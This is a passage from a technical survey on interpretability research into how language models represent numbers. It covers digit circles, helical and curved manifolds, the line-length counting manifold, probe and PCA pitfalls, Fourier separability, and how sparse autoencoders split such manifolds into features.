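Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses the digit circles by taking prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite point on its circle at layer 3, which should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and close to it in about half. Shifting the activation along a single value direction gave the exact number less than 1 percent of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact hits means the model may also use another representation.

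Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that language models' similarity ratings for numbers reflected both digits and magnitude. They asked six models to rate every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then predicted the ratings from a logarithmic distance between the values and from edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61 percent of the variance, edit distance alone 21 percent, and both together 73 percent.

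The context in which the numbers appeared changed these shares. Writing the numbers as int(42), which marks an integer in many programming languages, lowered the share for edit distance to 16 percent. Writing them as str(42), which marks a string of characters, raised it to 31 percent and lowered the share for logarithmic distance to 41 percent. Inside Llama 3.1 8B, the output of a probe trained to read logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some correlation with edit distance is unavoidable because numbers close in value often share digits.

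For two-digit numbers, edit distance is 1 if the numbers share a digit in the same place and 2 otherwise, and the digit code has the same pattern. A similarity table for 10 to 99 should therefore be compared with numerical distance and edit distance at the same time. It also helps to collect the numbers both as quantities and as labels, such as room numbers.

### The task and the wording

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) examined the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and properties such as parity. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the leading principal components from one task usually captured less than 20 percent of the variance in another. For the closest pair of tasks, "the number after" and "the number before", the figure was 36 to 42 percent.

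The arrangement of the numbers was much more stable than its location. After a linear map from one task to another, correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90. Correlations can be that high by chance with only nine numbers and five sentences per task, so a stricter comparison is more convincing, in which Hu and colleagues allowed only shifts, rotations and uniform scaling between tasks. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, against 0.077 or more when they shuffled the numbers.

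A subspace fitted on counting sentences may miss the numbers in an addition prompt, even though the same curve is present in other directions. An ablation that removes the counting subspace and leaves addition intact would then be weak evidence against a manifold. Averaging over tasks before fitting is also risky, because it can blur several copies of the curve into one. The experimenter should fit the subspace on the task in which they will later intervene.

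Each task needs more than one sentence template. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports probes that predicted the logarithm of a number almost perfectly (R² above 0.998) and attributes this to overfitting to very specific prompt formats. The wording has to vary before the number, because in a model that reads from left to right, later words cannot affect the activation at the number. In "The number 42 is a quantity", for example, changing the words after 42 leaves the activation at 42 unchanged. Likewise, if the prompt is a fixed instruction followed by "42 + 7 =", a hundred prompts that differ only in the second operand all give the same activation at 42.

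Some wordings make a number mean something else, such as a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a subspace specific to year-like numbers, which is a reason to avoid both prompts that open with words such as "In" and values such as 1995. Levy and Geva's range runs to 2,000, so it includes about a hundred such values.

The model also has to be able to do the task. All three models were much better at addition when Kantamneni and Tegmark included an instruction such as "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J then solved 80.5 percent of the 10,000 problems, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. For patching, they kept only problems the model solved. The models made more mistakes with large operands, so this filter removes large numbers more often than small ones. The experimenter has to even out the counts afterwards.

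### Written and computed numbers

A result about numbers written in the prompt may not carry over to numbers the same model computes. In "42 + 7 =", part of the geometry of 42 may come directly from the token's input vector, whereas the model has to compute 49. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the operands to the last token, and later layers build the sum there. A helix in a + b described the activations at that position well in GPT-J but less well in Llama 3.1 8B, even though a helix worked for Llama's operands.

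If the model has to compute a number that isn't in the prompt, the geometry cannot come from the input vector. But the model also prepares its output at the last token, so structure in late layers may belong to the answer token "49" and not to the quantity. The character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied avoids both problems because it appears in neither the text nor the output.

Sums are also unevenly distributed. If both operands run from 0 to 99, 100 ordered pairs add up to 99 but only 13 add up to 12, and 4,950 of the 10,000 pairs add up to 100 or more. A balanced set needs the same number of pairs for each sum. With two-digit operands, every sum from 39 to 99 has at least 20 ordered pairs. Even in a balanced set, small sums have small operands, so the fit should include the operands as competing predictors.

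### The layer

Probe scores are a poor basis for choosing a layer. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, also by Cacioli, fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, and the fit was perfect at every layer. Clear geometry can also mislead. In the study of digit-count boundaries, Cacioli added the direction separating numbers below 10 from the rest to the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct while the model compared two numbers. He measured the change in the model's confidence, defined as the gap between the logits of the two answers, and repeated the test with random vectors of the same length.

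| Layer | Change with the boundary direction | Change with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The geometry was clearest near layer 23, where adding the boundary direction had less than a tenth of the effect it had at layer 5. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the one with the most influence on the model's output. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because he set the length of the added vector by the size of the probe's weights. A probe needs smaller weights where the two groups are further apart, so the added vector may have been shortest where the geometry was clearest. Random directions also lost most of their effect in later layers. The boundary direction had about 70 times their effect at layer 5 and 34 times at layer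 23. These results come from a single model, and scaling the added vector to the distance between the groups would make the layers easier to compare.

Effects in late layers can also be weak for a simpler reason. Once attention has copied a number to the last token, changing it at its original position has little effect on the answer. A practical way to choose layers is to patch the whole activation at the number's token, one layer at a time, and run the other tests at the layers where this changes the answer. In GPT-J, that suggests using the layers before layers 9 to 14. The raw input vectors are also a poor choice, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their fits improved sharply between the input and the output of the first layer.

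### A dataset to start from

The numbers from 10 to 99 are a good range for a first experiment. They all have two digits, and each is one token in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 and two tokens in Qwen2.5. Single-digit numbers can be collected too, but should stay out of the fit.

Each number appears as a quantity, as the first operand of an addition, and as a label, with 20 different openings for each use. This gives 60 activations per number and 5,400 in total. Every number should appear with every opening, so that an opening's own effect is the same for all numbers and subtracting the opening's mean activation removes it. Ten openings per use are for fitting and the other ten are for testing. Computed sums need a separate set of 1,220 prompts, with 20 operand pairs for each sum from 39 to 99.

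The experimenter should fix the split between numbers before looking at any activation:

| Set | Numbers | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | the seven left in each decade | 63 |
| Choosing the layer and the periods | one per decade, at random | 9 |
| Random test | one per decade, at random | 9 |
| Units-digit test | 13, 23, ..., 93 | 9 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark used both kinds of test. Their helix still worked when they fitted it to 80 percent of the numbers and patched with the rest. Digit features would also pass a random test like this, which is why the numbers ending in 3 form a separate set. For the second test, they fitted a helix with period 100 to all numbers not ending in 3, and the held-out numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. A digit code would probably have placed them similarly, because the tens digit alone puts 93 among the nineties.

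The test becomes informative when the fit includes the short periods and has to predict the units position of 93. A curve with periods 2, 5 and 10 describes the ten units digits with six coefficients per dimension: a constant, two each for periods 10 and 5, and one for period 2. With numbers ending in 3 held out, the nine remaining digits are enough to determine these coefficients. Adding periods 10/3 and 5/2 raises the count to ten, which is too many for nine digits to determine where numbers ending in 3 should lie. The means and principal components computed before the fit must also exclude the held-out numbers, or information about those numbers leaks into the prediction.

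## Measuring the dimension and order of number activations

The dataset is enough to give a first description of the geometry without changing the model's computation. The measurements show which curve or subspace is worth intervening on, and they rule out some codes.

### From activations to a spectrum

The experimenter starts with one layer and one use of the numbers, such as quantities. They average each fitting number's activations over the ten fitting openings to get 63 centroids, then subtract the centroids' mean from each. Principal component analysis gives the variances λ₁, λ₂, …, from largest to smallest. If each number had its own perpendicular direction, 62 components would each have 1.6 percent of the variance.

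The participation ratio condenses the whole list into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals k when k components share the variance equally, and is less than k when their shares are unequal. For the artificial codes of a hundred numbers, it is 99 for perpendicular directions, 18 for digits, about 17 for random directions in 20 dimensions and 4 for the two circles. It therefore can't distinguish digit features from moderately superposed number features.

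Ten prompts per number leave noise in each centroid, and this noise imitates dedicated features. Every centroid keeps its own random remainder, and in a space of several thousand dimensions these remainders are almost perpendicular to each other. A second set of centroids, computed from the ten test openings, solves the problem. Write aₙ and bₙ for the centred centroids of number n in the two halves, and vᵢ for the components of the first half. The variance that both halves share along vᵢ is

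sᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ (aₙ·vᵢ)(bₙ·vᵢ),

where N is the number of centroids. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it averages out. The experimenter uses sᵢ in place of λᵢ and stops at the component where it drops to about zero. To see how large sᵢ can get by chance, one can reassign the activations within each opening to random numbers, average again and repeat the whole analysis.

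### Sorting the cosines by number

The spectrum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so the next step uses their labels. The experimenter builds a table with the numbers in ascending order along both sides and enters the cosine between aₙ and bₘ in row n and column m. The diagonal entries compare each number's centroids from the two halves and show how reliable those centroids are. Averaging along the lines parallel to the diagonal gives similarity as a function of the difference between two numbers. Smooth bands beside the diagonal suggest a curve, while a grid of lines every ten numbers suggests that numbers with the same units digit have similar activations.

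Order could be scored as the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two numbers' centroids and the distance between the numbers. Computing the centroids and then shuffling their labels a thousand times shows what scores to expect without order. Digit features would also produce a stronger correlation than the shuffled labels, because numbers in the same decade have similar activations and are numerically close.

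A stricter shuffle relabels the digits consistently. For example, every tens digit 4 becomes a 7 and every units digit 2 becomes a 5, so the centroid of 42 takes the label 75. A plain digit code has ten separate directions per digit place, with no order among them, so relabelling leaves its table unchanged. If the score drops after relabelling, the network represents the digits in order. Digit circles such as those of Levy and Geva would also lose their order, so the test doesn't distinguish them from a curve in the number's value.

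### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The line-count study by Gurnee and colleagues is the most detailed published measurement of this kind. They took varied prose, removed the line breaks and put in new ones at the last word boundary before a fixed width, which ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer the width from earlier lines, and by the third line it predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability. The quantity of interest at each token is the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the current token.

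They averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components held 95 percent of the variance among the 150 means. If each count had its own perpendicular feature, the variance would spread evenly over 149 components, and any six would hold 4 percent. The means form a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twisting curve in the next three.

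The linear probe's R² of 0.985 is compatible with this curve. Half a cosine wave, falling from 1 to −1 over the range, flattens at both ends but still has an R² of 0.986 with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why one dimension would not keep neighbouring counts distinct. Spacing 150 counts far enough apart to withstand noise would require a very long line, with vectors much larger at one end than at the other. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before using them, which keeps only their direction, and a line that misses the origin spans an angle of at most 180 degrees, however long it is. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep the counts apart with vectors of similar length.

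They also trained a classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts. Its root mean square error was 5 characters, and outputs for higher counts responded to a wider range of counts. Each output responded most strongly near its own count, more weakly further away, and then somewhat more strongly again. This pattern, called ringing, also appears in the cosines between the mean activations, between the classifier's weights, and between the sparse features found for the count.

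### Ringing as a result of packing

The explanation starts from an ideal table of similarities, in which each count resembles its neighbours and is perpendicular to all distant counts. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues place the counts on a circle to avoid the ends of the range, then find the five-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error. As in the step from the perpendicular code to the two-circle code, only the strongest waves remain. A few slow waves can't add up to one narrow peak on a flat background, so the similarity between distant counts ripples instead of staying at zero.

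The second model simulates 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, without using Fourier analysis. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in numerical order and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippling curve, and the cosine similarities between them show two rings. A narrower zone of attraction or more dimensions makes the curve bend more sharply, and in three dimensions it looks like the seam of a baseball. The simulation shows that crowding is enough to produce ringing. It doesn't show that training applies these forces, because the attraction and repulsion already specify the desired pattern of similarity.

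Two measurements in Claude support the explanation. Waves of fixed frequency explained at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number. The small gap is consistent with responses widening at high counts, since a wave of fixed frequency can't widen with them. Over the first four layers, the similarity peaks became narrower and the secondary rings grew higher, as expected when narrower peaks are packed into few dimensions.

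### Attempts to repeat the result in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the analysis on open-weight models. It uses 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and fits a linear probe for the character count at every layer. The table gives the best layer for each model and the share of the centroids' variance that three components explain.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
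|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

A compact, ordered curve also appears in models other than Claude. Training data seem to matter more than size, because Pythia-410m predicts 63.8 percent of the line breaks, while the larger GPT-2-XL predicts only 19.7 percent. These models' curves are simpler than Claude's. Their structure is clearest in the first three components, and little is consistent in the next three. The probes are also less accurate than Claude's, and their accuracy peaks in later layers.

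Some of these differences may come from the text. With a single line width of 150 characters, a token 110 characters into the line is always about 40 characters from the end, so the same curve could represent the characters used or the characters left. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, which separates the two, and found that Claude represents both. Repeating the experiment with several widths would give a better comparison.

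T-Tech also measured how fast the curve turns in the plane of the first two components. In the three stronger models it measured, one full turn takes about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes is close to the line length. This match is weaker evidence for a helix than it seems, because GPT-2, whose probe barely works, has a fitted turn of 177 characters, and principal components tend to produce slow turns of about this length from any smooth series.

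### Fitting a generalized helix

A formula with a fixed shape is more demanding than a count of components. For the numbers from 0 to 99, Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation at a given layer as

h(n) = C·B(n),

B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), ..., cos(2πn/T₄), sin(2πn/T₄)],

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. B(n) is a column of nine known functions: one straight line and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. The matrix C holds one direction in activation space for each function. To find C, they reduce the activations to 100 principal components, fit the nine functions to each component by linear regression and convert the result back to the full space.

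Reducing the activations to 100 components probably loses nothing, because the instruction before the first operand is fixed, which leaves only a hundred different activations to fit. For whole numbers, sin(2πn/2) is always zero, so only eight of the nine functions contribute. If each of the hundred numbers had its own perpendicular direction, any eight functions could explain only about 8 percent of the variance, so the fraction that the fit explains tests the dedicated-feature account.

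Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because GPT-J's activations have strong Fourier peaks there. The distances and cosines between the activations for pairs of numbers repeat with the same periods. The directions in C for different periods are mostly perpendicular, so each circle lies in its own plane.

The case for period 100 is weaker. In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about slow waves, and they chose this one partly because its Fourier component is large and partly because people count in base 10. A wave of period 100 is also hard to distinguish from a straight line over the numbers from 0 to 99. A sine of that period alone explains about 61 percent of their variance, so a regression can shift weight between the two with little loss. A good fit therefore can't show whether the model stores magnitude on a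 line, a slow circle or some other gently bent curve. The helix also doesn't capture the whole structure, since patching it into the model worked less well than patching in nine principal components on three of the six tasks tested.

### Waves from any smooth series

Principal components of a smooth series look like waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) is a commentary on a paper by Shinn about these "phantom oscillations" in brain recordings. Smoothness over time or space is enough to cause them, and so are small shifts between otherwise identical signals. Very different datasets can therefore have nearly the same components.

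*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how small shifts in neurons' responses add components. If every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped curve z(t), the data have one component. If each neuron's curve is shifted by its own small time τ, its response is approximately z(t) + τz′(t). The slope z′ adds a second component with one peak and one trough, and higher-order terms add components that oscillate faster. The same would happen if an activation's coordinates responded to slightly different ranges of numbers.

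The effect is large enough to matter for the line-count spectrum. A code could have one perpendicular direction for every threshold, so that the activation for 42 contains the directions "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to "at least 42". Such a code has the statistics of a random walk, and its principal components are cosines with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on over the range. The component with k half cycles accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61, 15 and 7 percent for the first three. Although the code uses a separate dimension for every step, the first six components hold 91 percent of the variance, and the participation ratio is 2.5.

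A code that needs 149 dimensions for 150 counts can therefore still have most of its variance in a few wave-like components. The angle between successive steps from one centroid to the next is more informative. On a gently bending curve, successive steps point in almost the same direction, so their cosine is close to 1. In the threshold code the cosine is 0, and with a perpendicular direction for each number it is −0.5, because the first step adds the direction that the second removes. For number tokens, steps of ten are better than steps of one because they leave parity and the units digit unchanged. The two steps should be computed from different halves of the data, or noise in the centroid they share will make the cosine too low.

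*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, states that in phantom oscillations each component usually has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. It argues that its networks' embeddings of proton numbers don't fit this pattern, because the two leading components show a split between even and odd numbers. By the same reasoning, the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J are probably not phantoms. A smooth series would have less power at period 10 than at periods 20 or 30, and least of all at period 2. This reasoning doesn't rule out that the circle of period 100 is a phantom.

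Ringing also distinguishes Claude from the threshold code. In both, the cosine between two centred centroids falls with distance and turns negative, but it becomes positive again only in Claude.

### Averaging over the model's own mistakes

Centroids can also be smoother than the activations behind them. Suppose Claude stored the character count on 150 perpendicular directions, one per count, but its count was often wrong. At a true count of 42, it might activate the direction for 39 in one text and the direction for 46 in another. The centroid for 42 would then mix many directions, and the centroid for 43 would be almost the same mixture shifted by one count.

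The size of this effect is easy to calculate if we treat the range as a circle and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Averaging over the errors shrinks a wave with k cycles in N counts by the factor exp(−2π²σ²k²/N²). Variance is the square of size, so the variances of the components are proportional to

exp(−4π²σ²k²/N²), for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

The classifier's typical error suggests σ = 5. With N = 150, the first three values are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.67, and the sum over all k is 3.73. Each value occurs twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine, so six components hold 2.47/3.73, or about 66 percent, of the variance, even though the model in this example uses 150 perpendicular directions. The participation ratio falls from 149 to about 11. Splitting the data into halves doesn't correct this, because the model makes the same kinds of mistakes in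 both.

The measured 95 percent is well above 66 percent, so this amount of blurring doesn't explain Claude's spectrum. But the margin depends heavily on σ. An error of 10 characters would put 95 percent of the variance in six components. The classifier's responses widen at high counts, which suggests that errors are larger there and may reach 10 characters, but the classifier may also make mistakes that the model doesn't.

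The ringing, where the cosine rises again after falling with distance, is stronger evidence against blurred dedicated features. Before centring, such features would give two numbers a distance d apart a cosine of exp(−d²/4σ²), which falls towards zero and stays there. Centring lowers the floor to about −0.13 but doesn't make the cosine rise again. The comparison must use the full activations, because reducing the blurred code to six components would make it ring too.

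For the open models, blurring is a more serious rival explanation. A probe with an R² of 0.791 on counts spread evenly up to 150 is typically off by about 20 characters. If all of that error came from the model, perpendicular features would put 94 percent of the variance in three components and almost all of it in six. T-Tech measured 97.1 and 98.0 percent in Llama. Some of the error must come from the probe, however, and with half as much blurring, perpendicular features would put only 67 percent of the variance in three components. Still, a high concentration of variance doesn't indicate a precise code, since Gemma-3-4B has the highest concentration in the table and the second-worst probe.

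### Looking at single activations

Examining activations before averaging them solves this problem. If the model uses dedicated features, each activation contains one complete direction, even if it is the direction for the wrong count. Projecting single activations onto the six leading components would hide this, because those components vary as slow waves with the count. Even if each count had its own perpendicular direction, those directions would trace a smooth curve when projected onto them.

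The part outside those components is more useful for telling the two hypotheses apart. Six waves capture only 6/150, or 4 percent, of the squared length of each dedicated direction. An experimenter can remove these waves from every activation and train a new classifier on what is left. If the network uses dedicated features, the new classifier should read the count almost as well as before, but if it uses a curve confined to six dimensions, the classifier should do no better than chance. Real models may fall between these outcomes. In Claude, six components cover 82 percent of the variance among the original classifier's 150 weight vectors, so that classifier also relies on something outside a six-dimensional space, or has fitted some noise.

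Single activations can also show whether intermediate values have their own positions in the representation. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations into the plane of the seven weekdays. The early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. Either a continuous circle or a strong "Monday" feature combined with a weak one for the neighbouring day would produce this result. The two explanations differ outside the plane, where only separate features would add a component for the second day.

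Blurring matters mainly for quantities that the model has to compute. When 42 is a single token in the prompt, its activations are very unlikely to represent 39 instead, so blurring should have little effect on the centroids of written numbers. For computed sums, the experimenter can remove most of the blurring by keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Some may remain, because the measured layer may hold a rough value that later layers correct.

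### Fourier peaks and separable classes

The short periods avoid phantom waves. But as the number line example showed, power at the harmonics of period 10 doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the units digit.

Fu and colleagues give the general relation between power and separation as a theorem. Sort the N numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T. The between-class scatter S_B describes how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter S_W describes how far the numbers lie from their own class average. Let Φ_T be the total Fourier power at the harmonics of period T. Then

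Φ_T = N · tr(S_B),

where the trace tr adds up the scatter in all directions. If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can identify the class better than chance. The converse fails, since vectors with any amount of power can still keep every linear classifier close to chance.

Power fails to guarantee separation because it says nothing about S_W. A probe needs a direction v in which the classes are far apart compared with their own width, so the relevant quantity is the largest value of

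(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v).

If the class averages differ mostly in directions where members of each class also vary a lot, this ratio is small and the classes overlap.

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens and examined the input vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999. They scored linear probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 100 for perfect classification. The transformer scored 96 for parity and 85 for the units digit. An LSTM with added residual connections also learned separable classes. Probes failed on the plain LSTM, despite the large peaks in its spectrum, because its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. A spectrum alone is therefore poor evidence for digit features or for a helix.

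Swapping numbers between passages of the training text substantially lowered the probe scores, and allowing at most two numbers per sequence lowered the scores for periods 5 and 10. Separable classes therefore seem to need text in which numbers occur with related words and with each other. The peaks remained after every change to the text.

An experimenter who finds a peak should also report a probe's score on numbers left out of its training. This score helps test whether each number has its own feature. If 42 had a direction unrelated to all others, a probe trained without 42 could not predict its last digit.

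Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, used a probe with a built-in table of sines and cosines to read whole numbers from hidden states. They replaced the numbers in word problems, dates, diagnostic codes and recipes with random ones and kept 100 numbers out of the probe's training. In six models, the probe identified the held-out numbers with more than 90 percent accuracy at most layers and more than 70 percent at all but three. This result is hard to reconcile with each number having its own unrelated direction. It doesn't favour a curve over digit features, because digit features also pass tests on randomly chosen numbers and enough sines and cosines can reproduce any pattern in the digits.

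They also compared the tables of cosines between models. In every pair of models, the tables were more similar for number tokens than for random tokens, and the 63 strongest Fourier frequencies were the same in all eight models. Token frequencies alone produce peaks, so some of this agreement may come from similar training text.

### Two indices for reducible features

Engels and colleagues turned their definition of a reducible feature into two measurements. Let f be the part of the activation under study. The separability index is

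S(f) = min I(a; b),

where a and b are the two parts into which a rotation splits f, I is their mutual information, and the minimum runs over all rotations. Mutual information is zero when knowing one part says nothing about the other, so a low index means that f consists of two independent features.

The mixture index looks for a flat slice that contains many of the points:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]).

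P is the fraction of activations that meet the condition, E is the average over activations, and the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. They set ε to 0.1. A high index means some readout is close to zero most of the time, as it would be for a feature that is usually absent.

They calculated both indices in two dimensions. For separability, they tried 1,000 angles, sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid and estimated the mutual information at each angle. For the mixture index, they used gradient descent to search for the best slice. On artificial data, the slice contained 64 percent of the points of a mixture and 18 percent of those of an irreducible feature. They then scored 1,000 clusters of sparse features from GPT-2 and ranked them by the product of S and 1 − M. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already found by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The indices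 are useful for narrowing a search, but many clusters without a known meaning scored just as high.

In artificial codes for a hundred numbers, the mixture index is high when each number or digit has its own direction, and much lower when the numbers lie on a circle. If each number has its own perpendicular direction, the readout along the direction for 42 is zero for the other 99 numbers, so the index is at least 0.99. In the digit code, the readout for tens digit 4 is zero for 90 of the hundred numbers, so the index is at least 0.90. For a hundred evenly spaced points on a single circle, the best slice contains only about 22 points, so the index is about 0.22.

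The index stops working when dedicated features overlap strongly. In the code with random directions in 20 dimensions, the readout for 42 is rarely close to zero, and a slice along it contains about 9 of the hundred numbers. Better slices exist, but any 20 points in 20 dimensions lie on a common flat slice, so an index above 0.20 is not informative about the code. The index therefore needs a space with few dimensions and many single activations, and a low value can't rule out dedicated features in heavy superposition.

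The separability index can help distinguish digit codes from the two-circle code. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, the tens and units digits are independent, so the plain digit code and a pair of digit circles both have an index of zero. The parts of the two-circle code are not independent, because the exact position on the slow circle determines the number and therefore the position on the fast circle. Noise of about five numbers along the slow circle would hide this dependence and make the two circles look as separable as two digits.

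## Judging the features that a sparse autoencoder finds

Many claims about number features come from sparse autoencoders rather than centroids. A researcher trains an autoencoder on a model's activations, finds a unit whose strongest examples all contain 42, and reports a "42 feature". But the artificial codes showed that a direction can pick out 42 even when all the numbers lie on a curve. The autoencoder's training objective favours one unit per number under both accounts, so the researcher is likely to find a unit for 42 in either case.

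### Why the loss favours one unit per number

A sparse autoencoder consists of units called latents. For an activation h, the encoder gives latent j the strength fⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·h + bⱼ). The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dⱼ, each of length 1, in proportion to those strengths. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖h − Σ fⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalises the total strength, with λ as its weight.

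If the reconstruction is exact, the strengths must add up to at least the length of h, because a path of several steps can't be shorter than the straight line. They equal that length only if every active latent points along h. For a hundred numbers coded as vectors of length 1, the exact solution with the smallest total strength is therefore one latent per number, and this holds for all four artificial codes. In the digit code, building 42 from "tens digit 4" and "units digit 2" takes a total strength of 2/√2 = 1.41, while a latent that points along x(42) needs only 1. Given enough latents, training would replace twenty correct digit features with a hundred number latents. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents, but using a single latent for 42 still frees a slot for another latent.

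The encoder limits how narrowly a latent can respond. A latent for 42 must be inactive at 41 and 43, which score 0.998 on the single circle. The encoder would have to multiply the small remaining difference by about 500, which would also multiply the noise by the same factor. In the two-circle code, the neighbours score 0.90, so a factor of about 10 is enough. Single-number latents are therefore quite plausible for a helix.

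Latents are usually labelled by their top examples, which can hide the range of numbers they respond to. A latent that fires from 38 to 46, and most strongly at 42, may have only 42s among its top examples. A tuning curve shows the whole range by plotting the latent's average activation for each number from 10 to 99. Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of latents that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after measuring their responses on synthetic text.

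### Autoencoders trained on a circle

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) used an L1 penalty to train autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1. The data contained no separate features, but autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 latents still divided the circle into arcs, with a different latent firing on each. With more latents, the arcs were shorter and the loss was slightly lower. The loss could keep falling until the autoencoder had dozens of latents.

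We can calculate the gain for an ideal encoder that writes each point as a sum of the two nearest directions. With n evenly spaced latents, the average total strength is tan(π/n)/(π/n).

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Arc on which each fires | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 1.006 |

The minimum is 1, so most of the saving comes from the first few latents, but each further one still saves a little. By contrast, one latent perfectly reconstructs a feature that is either on or off, and a second adds nothing, so the autoencoder does better to use the second for another feature. Michaud and colleagues show that an autoencoder would learn such on-or-off features one at a time, from the most common to the rarest. A manifold that occurs often can disrupt this order. In one of their simulations, a single manifold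 took so many latents that an autoencoder with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

The same paper contains the best evidence against this worry. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along it. The encoder recognises an arc by a threshold, and a long vector pointing elsewhere can pass the same threshold as a short one pointing straight at the arc. This is probably why finer arcs stop reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues consider varying length the more realistic case and leave open whether real autoencoders waste latents on manifolds. Number tokens may be closer to the plain circle, with its fixed radius, because a token either is 42 or isn't. Experimenters can check this by measuring how much the length of the number's part of the activation varies between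 prompts.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. It *captures* the manifold if a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point to within a set error. The same latents fire for every number, and only their strengths change. It *tiles* the manifold if different latents cover different stretches. *Shattering* is the clean form of tiling, in which roughly one latent fires on each stretch and the latents almost never fire together. *Dilution* falls between capturing and shattering. Several redundant latents fire on each stretch, their ranges overlap, and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

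Their size limit for capture is a little strict. A latent's strength can't be negative, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions. Covering the circle therefore takes at least three latents, unless a constant shift moves it into that wedge, and Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders used four. Two of the four point in opposite directions and never fire together, so mutual exclusion alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has tiled a curve.

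To test these ideas on known geometry, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 manifolds, including circles, helices, spheres and line segments, in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training points was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions explained it best, switched off the rest and measured how much of the variance the reconstruction kept.

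This score was highest when about four latents could be active. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents. With many more, redundant latents fired on every point and each became less specific. This peak is puzzling because four randomly chosen manifolds together fill about ten dimensions, more than four active latents can span. The latents grouped cleanly by manifold only when about 8 to 16 could be active, which fits the geometry better. The best setting therefore depends on how one scores capture.

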